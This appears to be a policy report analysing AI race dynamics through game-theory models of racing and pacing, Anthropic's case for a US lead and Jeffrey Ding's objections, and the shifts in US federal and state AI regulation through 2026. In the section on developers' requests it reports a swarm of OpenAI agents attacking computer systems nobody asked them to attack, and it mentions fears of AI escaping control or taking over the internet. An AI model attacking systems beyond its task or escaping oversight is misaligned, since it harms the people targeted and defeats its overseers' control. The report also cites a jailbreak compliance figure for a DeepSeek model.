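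When enmity is high, the danger is therefore greatest when the follower is behind but has good enough technology to stand a chance. It is lower when the follower is far behind or has drawn level. This suggests that other countries could make a desperate follower less dangerous in two opposite ways, by helping it catch up or by helping the leader move out of reach. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against adopting either as a general policy and think reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

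These results describe the best case because, where the model has several equilibria, the paper reports the one with the least risk. Real states may not reach it. The main pattern still holds under several changes to the model, including more than two competitors, disasters that harm only the state responsible, and a technology that never becomes perfectly safe.

### How safer technology can raise total risk

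The same model gives an example of the risk compensation described earlier. Making the strongest version safer reduces the chance that each use causes a disaster, but it can also lead states to deploy a version they would otherwise have left unused.

The paper's example sets enmity at 0.3 and starts with one state ahead. A level-2 state's safer option always carries a 5% risk, and only the risk of deploying the strongest version varies. Behaviour changes near two thresholds for that risk, 20% and 17%. The last column of the table comes from applying the model's rules at three chosen values of that risk.

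| Risk each time a state deploys its strongest version | What the states do while one is ahead | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait | 4% |
| 19% | The leader deploys its safer version and the follower waits | 10% |
| 15% | Both deploy their strongest versions | 16% |

Research that cut the risk of the strongest version from 25% to 15% would therefore make a disaster about four times as likely. The leader stops waiting at 19%, even though its own safer version is no safer than before. It expects both states to use their strongest versions if the follower draws level, so it tries to win before that happens.

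Below 17%, further safety research reduces the total risk because both states already deploy their strongest versions and cannot become less cautious. Even if the risk fell to just above 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the race would still end in disaster about 5% of the time, slightly more often than when the technology was at its most dangerous.

Higher enmity makes this reversal less likely. States desperate to win deploy their strongest versions even when the risk is high, so making those versions safer barely changes their choices and mostly helps. Safety research is more likely to backfire between rivals who are still holding back. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have held back from fielding for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety could persuade them to field these weapons while substantial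 risks remain.

The paper proves that such reversals can happen under certain conditions, but it does not estimate how often those conditions hold. It suggests that a small safety improvement to a dangerous system can be worse than none, and that researchers are more likely to help by making a large improvement, or by improving a less powerful system that states could use instead.

### Racing and pacing

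In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, knowledge grows at its own rate and states choose only what to deploy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in September 2026, instead models two firms that choose how fast to develop. Each can set its speed anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can match.

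That speed is g, a fixed number between 0 and 1 that measures how fast a safety threshold rises. The threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below it. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which over a year adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

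A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves, with α larger than β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but with no risk of a disaster, which would end all profits for both firms.

To compare the two, take an income of 1 that grows at rate x. If the firm discounts the future at rate r and faces a constant hazard λ, that income is worth 1/(r + λ − x) today. Two firms that start level on the safety threshold therefore get

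pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)), racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger both firms accept by racing, and the right side is the extra growth they get from it. If the hazard rises as AI moves further above the threshold, λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

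With the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5), pacing is worth 0.4. Racing is worth 0.43 at an effective hazard of 0.3, the same 0.4 at a hazard of 0.5, and 0.34 at a hazard of 0.9. The two firms are therefore better off pacing together once the hazard passes 0.5.

Being better off together does not guarantee that they will do it. Consider a leader on the safety threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from full speed to g, it loses (1 − g)α of growth, and its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. Slowing down alone pays only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example. The two thresholds give three cases:

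- Below 0.5, the firms race, and no equilibrium based on their current positions keeps them both on the safety threshold for good.
- From 0.5 to 1, both permanent racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to do so, and race if it expects the other to race.
- Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always raced.

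The width of the middle range is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much a rival's progress hurts. If a rival's progress did no harm, the two thresholds would coincide and firms would not need to trust each other. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds because pacing then gives up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, halves them to 0.25 and 0.5.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader chooses between racing forever and letting the follower catch up. If the leader starts above the safety threshold, it may run further ahead and then pause until either the threshold or the follower catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader doesn't pause, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and existing systems above the threshold would remain dangerous even during a pause.

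The size of the lead matters most in the middle range. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the leader starts exactly on it, 0.1 ahead of its rival. Slowing down and letting the rival catch up is worth 0.37 to the leader, compared with 0.34 for racing, so it slows down. With a lead of 0.4, slowing down is worth slightly less than racing, so the leader keeps racing. Under the equations, the turning point is a lead of about 0.29. If the leader slows down, its advantage shrinks until the follower catches up, and the two firms start to pace only after that. When the lead is long, the benefit of pacing comes too late to make up for what the leader gives up while waiting.

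Even with a lead of just 0.1, a leader slows down only if it believes the follower will slow down after catching up. If the follower keeps racing, racing is worth more to the leader (0.3448) than slowing down (0.3396). Above the upper threshold, a leader on the safety threshold slows down regardless of the size of its lead or what it expects the follower to do.

Converting these leads into months would require estimates of α, β, r, g and the hazard, so the numbers show the direction of the effect but not its real-world size. The model also assumes that firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account, and they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. For a state, α would measure the wealth and power it gains from its own progress, and β what it loses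 from its rival's.

### When progress is hidden

Pacing in the middle range depends on each side noticing when the other speeds up. But developers often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add to their analysis a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. Until a firm deploys a model, its rival doesn't know about it, and the model earns no profits and creates no risk.

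A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead before its rival can react. The rival can respond by racing too, but it never closes the gap. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, joint pacing in the model can survive a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09 because firms have less to fear from the race that would follow. Joint pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard is below the lower threshold, and survives any delay if the hazard is at or above the upper one.

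This seems to conflict with the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that secrecy can be safer than openness, but competitors can use the information differently in the two settings. In a race with a single decision, a state that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting precautions. When competitors can adjust their speed as they go, the prospect of being caught also deters cheating. Openness about unreleased models is therefore more useful if both sides are already trying to hold back, and more dangerous if neither is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that third-party evaluators working inside the companies could provide this openness.

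Slow detection is even more damaging in the companion model of *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Here a firm that stops developing can never restart, and the danger comes only from advancing the technology, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, the technology never advances past the point where the extra profit from pulling ahead of a stopped rival no longer justifies the risk. If detection is very slow, the firms may never stop, which would make disaster certain.

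Each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, and if trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection doesn't always help. A firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

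### Racing when disaster is likely

In the models discussed so far, a large enough danger makes competitors more careful. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it may not. The paper models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks.

Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it and π the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. An unsafe AGI costs each state D, whichever state deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

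first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I, second: −(1 − π)D.

The harm from a disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Being first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however bad a disaster would be.

Suppose π = 0.5, V = 6, I = 1 and D = 10. The first state to deploy expects to lose 3, and the second expects to lose 5. A state that thinks another is about to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI did not exist. If D rises to 100, the expected losses become 48 and 50, so deploying first is still better by 2.

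Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from V = 2, where being first becomes attractive, to V = 12, where deploying becomes worthwhile in itself. At D = 100 it runs from 2 to 102, so a worse disaster widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that, above a critical market size, firms in their model race towards AGI even though they expect a loss from achieving it.

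The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that one state will deploy now, since Tan compares only deploying first with deploying second. If both states wait instead, neither loses anything yet and π continues to rise. A state that expects its rival to wait faces a loss of 3 if it deploys and no loss if it waits, so it waits too, and the loss from disaster counts in full. Tan partly accepts this limit. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the paper describes a race already under way, and contrasts this with a RAND study in which states first decide whether to race and the fear of disaster can lead them to cooperate.

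Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), supports the objection. It models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with one in which both sides sabotage each other. New weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry less stable. When Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with harmful goals, cooperation can become possible. Whether a shared danger restrains rivals therefore seems to depend mostly on whether each believes the other could still stop.

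The cancellation also requires both states' systems to be equally safe. If they aren't, D stays in the calculation, multiplied by the difference in safety. A state that believes its own AGI is safer then has an extra reason to hurry, and that reason grows with the size of the disaster. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It is a familiar argument for racing, and it is dangerous if both states believe their own AGI is safer.

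Even in Tan's model, fear of disaster can hold a follower back if it trusts the leader's safety work more than its own. Suppose the follower's AGI would be safe with probability 0.4 and the leader's with probability 0.8, with V, I and D as in the first example. By the same formula, the follower would be 2.6 better off letting the leader win.

### What a larger lead changes

The models differ on the effect of a larger lead partly because the danger comes from a different competitor in each. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the danger specific to an unequal race comes from a follower whose version of the AI is worth gambling on. Increasing the lead helps if it makes that gamble hopeless, but a smaller increase leaves the follower just as willing to take it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most advanced AI creates risk, so the follower is harmless and the danger comes from a leader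 too far ahead to gain by waiting.

Tan argues that the benefit of a lead depends on how long the rival will be unable to deploy and whether the leader can be sure of this. A leader with reliable evidence that its rival is far from deployment can ignore the pressure to go first. In the example above, it would wait until V reached 12 instead of deploying at 2. That is still too early for the two states together, because the threshold rises to 22 when both states' losses are counted. The pressure returns when the follower learns that the leader is almost ready, because the follower may then deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

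In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a gap between states makes some things better and others worse than when the states are equal. In the case described earlier, where there is little uncertainty and the loser gets nothing, equal states can both pause once a disaster would be about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. But both can also keep racing until that ratio reaches about 8.9, so between those ratios the outcome depends on trust.

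With a lead of 0.2, trust no longer matters. The leader pauses once the ratio passes 1.4, but the follower pauses only above 3.6. A lead therefore removes the risk that two frightened states race only because each expects the other to. But a joint pause then requires the follower to fear disaster more than it would need to if the two states were equal.

All of these models simplify what a follower can do after falling behind. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower's AI becomes dangerous in its own right once it reaches a certain level of capability. The follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's does at full speed, and part of the gap closes every month as the leader's advances spread.

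Followers release their own models, so this assumption fits today's race better than the assumption that the follower is harmless. It also makes a few extra months of lead harder to treat as protection. A Chinese developer nine months behind would still have models it could deploy, just as one six months behind does. If models of that quality were enough to gain a decisive advantage or cause a disaster, the extra three months would not take China out of the race.

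## The case for a large lead, and how rivals at home can use it up

In May 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States should widen its lead in AI, partly for the sake of safety. The paper contrasts two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so a major advance released that year has no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese developers are only a few months behind because they still use smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation.

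Much of the paper is about power, and about keeping the strongest AI out of the hands of an authoritarian government. Its argument about safety depends on four premises:

- A close race makes developers release models sooner and with less testing, and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.
- A lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI.
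- The leader would use that time to be careful.
- The United States can secure such a lead without making matters worse.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a similar case in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety, and that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution.

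Anthropic gives little direct evidence that a close race makes developers careless. Most of its figures concern weak safeguards in China. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to care who leads, but they don't show that a developer tests less when a rival is close. The changes OpenAI and Anthropic made to their safety rules, described earlier, are better evidence of that effect.

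Anthropic assumes that the leader would use its time to be careful. In its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, though a leader that slows down to take precautions normally lets the follower catch up. The lead could grow despite precautions if a shortage of chips slowed Chinese developers more than the precautions slowed American ones. But the scenario includes no requirement that American developers slow down.

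Arguing for a lead may also raise the perceived stakes of the race. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. By the formula s = Δ/e, doubling the lead (Δ) adds no safety if enmity (e) also doubles because both governments come to believe that defeat would be twice as bad. If Amodei is right about the stakes, though, enmity would be high even if no one made this argument.

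Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, which would limit its Chinese competitors' access to chips, stop them from copying its models, and promote American AI abroad. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not evidence that any premise is false.

### Ding's replies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of Anthropic's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, starting with when transformative AI will arrive. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic expected it in 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away.

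Ding's main objection concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army. Anthropic says a government with a new military AI capability could field it "in weeks, not years". Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examined more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons.

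If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of one or two years is worth less, and the side effects of pursuing it matter more. Ding gives the example of chip controls, which may push China to build an independent chip industry. That would matter little if the contest ended in 2028 but a lot if it lasted until 2040. Anthropic replies that China's big investments in chips began before the controls, and that its developers still depend on American hardware despite them.

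Ding also doubts that China would gain more than the United States from models of equal quality. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has large cloud companies. He also rejects the choice between a democratic and an authoritarian AI system, because the two countries' technologies are mixed. The American company Perplexity, for instance, has offered its subscribers models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek.

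Ding is more tentative about safety itself. He is "not convinced" that a large American lead produces safer outcomes and asks researchers to study the question more closely. He quotes Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that adding teams to a race can sometimes reduce the danger. But that finding is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. In the same model, a longer lead allows more safety when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* would support Ding's doubts better, since it shows that a follower may gamble because it is behind. So would the model by Jensen and colleagues, in which a modest increase in a lead can do harm.

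Ding's remaining objection is that tighter chip controls make China less willing to work with the United States on safety. That reluctance would be particularly damaging if governments came to rely on features built into chips to check that both sides were keeping an agreement. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, but thinks Anthropic should have acknowledged this drawback.

### If AI speeds up its own spread

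The obvious objection to Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, can help people adopt it. Ding concedes that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it begins to improve itself, but he points to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which it worked. An economy or an army would have to make such adjustments on an enormous scale. A reader commented under the article that Ding still did not take very rapid progress seriously.

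The events of 2026 support the view that AI is developing quickly. By September, Amodei (2026) was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Some uses also spread quickly. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But this evidence does not show that hospitals, factories or armies can reorganise in weeks.

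Ding's historical evidence matters less for safety than for national power, because an AI system that attacks computer networks or escapes its developer's control can do great damage before most businesses have adopted it. Slow diffusion would also strengthen the case for caution, since a country that lost the lead for a few months would lose little while the technology was still spreading. It could therefore slow down even without a lead of 12 to 24 months.

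The lead a country needs in order to be cautious also depends on how much the precautions would set it back. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates request would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, while the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. If those figures are right, the United States already has a large enough lead to adopt such measures. The estimate does not cover a long slowdown in development, which some developers have since proposed.

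### What the Manhattan Project did with its lead

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is a case of a leader that learned its rival had dropped out. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in early 1944. He had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one. In his 1985 memoir, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

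Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that Germany had given up its bomb programme. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Almost everyone else stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb ten weeks later. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that its scientists had never worked harder to speed up the project than after the German surrender.

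The comparison supports the limited point that the people running the project had justified it by the danger from one rival, but continued for other reasons, including a new rival, when that danger disappeared. The American missile build-up also continued after the United States discovered how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

The comparison is weak in other respects. The United States was still at war with Japan in 1945, so delay meant more deaths, which is not obviously true of delaying an AI model. AI developers can also take more care without stopping their work, whereas Rotblat's colleagues were choosing whether to finish a weapon. A single wartime project is not enough evidence to establish how companies would behave in peacetime.

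The record of today's developers is mixed. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen the safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at both companies, disagreed when he resigned from Anthropic that September. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in a post quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

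Coxon was describing a race between two American companies. Los Alamos had no competitor in its own country, so its managers could have slowed down without losing to a domestic rival. An American AI developer that slows down could lose to another American company, however far behind China is.

### Why developers in one country race each other

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models this domestic race without foreign rivals. Three developers go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers.

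Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. With Gan's parameter values, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. If developers learned nothing from that research, delay would only add risk, and nobody in the model would slow down.

Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe

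P = 1 − e^−H.

The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers H, so a value of 1% means that H falls by 0.01. Developers keep slowing down as long as this value makes up for what they lose by waiting.

Each developer has two reasons not to wait. Money next month is worth 0.25% less than money now, and only one developer wins the commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time in a three-way tie. Starting from a tie, arriving a month sooner is worth 2.5% to the developer because of the contest and 0.25% because the money comes earlier, for a total of 2.75%.

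The developer compares this gain with only part of the danger. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three companies, and each counts only the third of the loss that it would bear itself. Gan calls the uncounted part the hazard externality. A developer therefore accepts a month of delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%.

If a common rule set the same research share for all three developers, none could gain on the others, so the prize would no longer reward speed. The rule would also reflect the whole hazard. Delay would then be worthwhile whenever it lowered the hazard by at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower than without the rule.

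The table gives the results for several cases.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
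| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The numbers in the first row are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then made the contest just strong enough for three developers to choose a 50% research share. The other rows follow from those choices and are not forecasts. Gan also considers a case in which every developer uses 25% of its compute for safety. Racing then ends in catastrophe 53.6% of the time, and a common rule reduces this to 4.1%. Racing cancels part of the benefit of the extra safety work because developers raise their research share from 50% to 75%.

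If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Coordination still helps, but the contest for the commercial prize accounts for less of the difference between racing and coordination. Its share is 44%, compared with 65% when the risk is 75%, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. When the risk is below about 12%, even with no prize for speed, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make developers race faster than Gan assumed.

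In these results, the common rule lengthens takeoff by 51 months when there is no limit on delay. If China continued at full speed, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic proposes would cover less than half of that. A delay of 12 months would use up a 12-month lead. It would also reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, but only if all of the country's developers slowed down together.

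### More firms, open findings and one firm's restraint

The domestic race gets faster as more developers join it, because each one takes into account a smaller part of the shared danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. This result depends partly on assuming that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, research shares can fall as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

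The model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reaches a similar conclusion, but its firms share a fixed pool of resources, whereas each new firm in Gan's model brings its own compute. A country with many frontier developers may therefore have more trouble using its lead for safety than a country with two. Reducing the number of developers would also concentrate the technology in fewer companies.

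Complete openness would slow the race without reducing the number of firms. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and each one's research would advance the whole industry and add to a danger it fully shared. In Gan's model, developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some findings private. Published findings would also reach China, so ending the race at home this way could give away the national lead that was supposed to make caution possible.

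One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a coordinated slowdown. If one of the three cuts its research share to the coordinated level of 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter as much as it would if all three kept to that limit. Voluntary promises also tend to break down, because each developer gains by speeding up while the others hold back. The White House Accord of September 2026 asks companies for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave this incentive, and the race, unchanged.

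### What developers asked for

Developers began to ask for common limits in 2026. A public letter on pacing appeared in July, and Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic promised to do this unilaterally. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

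Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He wrote that an extra year or two of work on controlling AI could greatly reduce the risk.

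Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let the United States keep its lead. This is hard to reconcile with the one or two years he hoped to gain, because a delay that long would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic was hoping for in May. The lead CAISI measured in June was about six months. The United States would stay ahead only if China slowed too, either by agreement or because its developers depended on American chips and models. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reports that Amodei accepted this limit and said the United States could slow down only so far as China would not catch up. When President Trump was asked the same week whether he would support slowing down, he answered only "China".

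Rivals at home reacted more warmly. Gibson reports that xAI founder Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees the company was considering slowing development. In Gan's model, such statements have little effect until a rule binds every developer.

By November Amodei was asking for legislation. His second essay on pacing proposed risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for all frontier development. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He also acknowledged that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", which is in tension with the argument that a lead provides more time. In early December he said he would support a pause if it were verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO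 backs AI pause on one condition*).

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

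A limit on capability would work differently from Gan's limit on research. Developers could still race to reach the limit, but whichever one first proved its safeguards would then move past it before the others. Competition might then reward safety work, provided that the test of safeguards was demanding and nobody could cheat on the measure of capability.

Critics suspect that such rules would protect the companies already in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower one. Amodei acknowledges that his earlier support for regulation drew accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

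Gan's model partly supports the critics. If every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its place, and the common rule is by definition the one that maximises the developers' combined payoff, so a cartel would choose it too. Gan distinguishes an agreement on the pace of research from an agreement on prices, but does not claim that exempting developers from competition law would be harmless. The same rule produces the largest reduction in risk in the model, so it is not bad for everyone else just because it benefits the companies.

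Much depends on who sets the limits and who must obey them. Amodei's June proposal would require independent testing only for models above a certain amount of compute, so small companies would be exempt until they approached the frontier. It would also let the government block dangerous releases, including Anthropic's. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to a limit, but someone else would have to set it. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would give Congress a say in setting limits, whereas OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among the developers.

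## How US policy on AI safety has changed, and whether the lead explains it

By December 2026, neither Congress nor a president had limited how fast American developers could build stronger AI, but federal policy on AI safety had changed direction twice in three years. The Biden administration required reports on large models. The Trump administration scrapped that requirement, then introduced voluntary testing and audits in 2026. These changes provide a test of Anthropic's premise that a close race makes governments reluctant to regulate.

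Three predictions are worth comparing:

- Secure lead: a government that believes its country is safely ahead can afford safety rules, so rules should tighten when the gap is wide.
- Fear: a government that is afraid of losing the lead removes rules, so they should loosen when a rival closes in.
- Domestic politics: rules follow incidents, elections and lobbying, whatever the gap.

The secure-lead and fear predictions can both be true, because under each, safety standards rise and fall with the size of a country's lead. They differ when a government is well ahead but still afraid of losing that lead.

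### Required reports and their removal

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building or planning to build very large general models. Each company had to describe its training runs, say who held the trained parameters and explain how it protected them from theft. It also had to submit results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to cover any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence events and the model's ability to copy itself.

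The duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 12 days to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold.

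These rules gave the government information about a model but no power to stop its release. They also depended on a president's order, so the next president could cancel them without Congress. Donald Trump canceled them on his first day back in office in January 2025, as Mondaq notes. Three days later he signed an order telling officials to end all of the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026).

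The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute to test models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", but developers continued to send it their models voluntarily.

The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July. It described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and called for removing regulations that slowed the private sector. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening among the plan's tools against foreign rivals. The administration was therefore loosening rules for American developers while tightening them for foreign competitors, and it cited the lead over China as the reason for both.

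### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

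California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares it with SB 53. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by independent assessors and incident reports within 72 hours. It would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose compute cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones. SB 53 requires no such audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

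Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, although they still had to send confidential summaries to the state. Anthropic supported the bill, two industry groups opposed it, and three more said they would oppose it unless legislators changed it.

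New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version, which closely follows California's SB 53, in March 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two laws now have largely the same scope. Enforcement in New York starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

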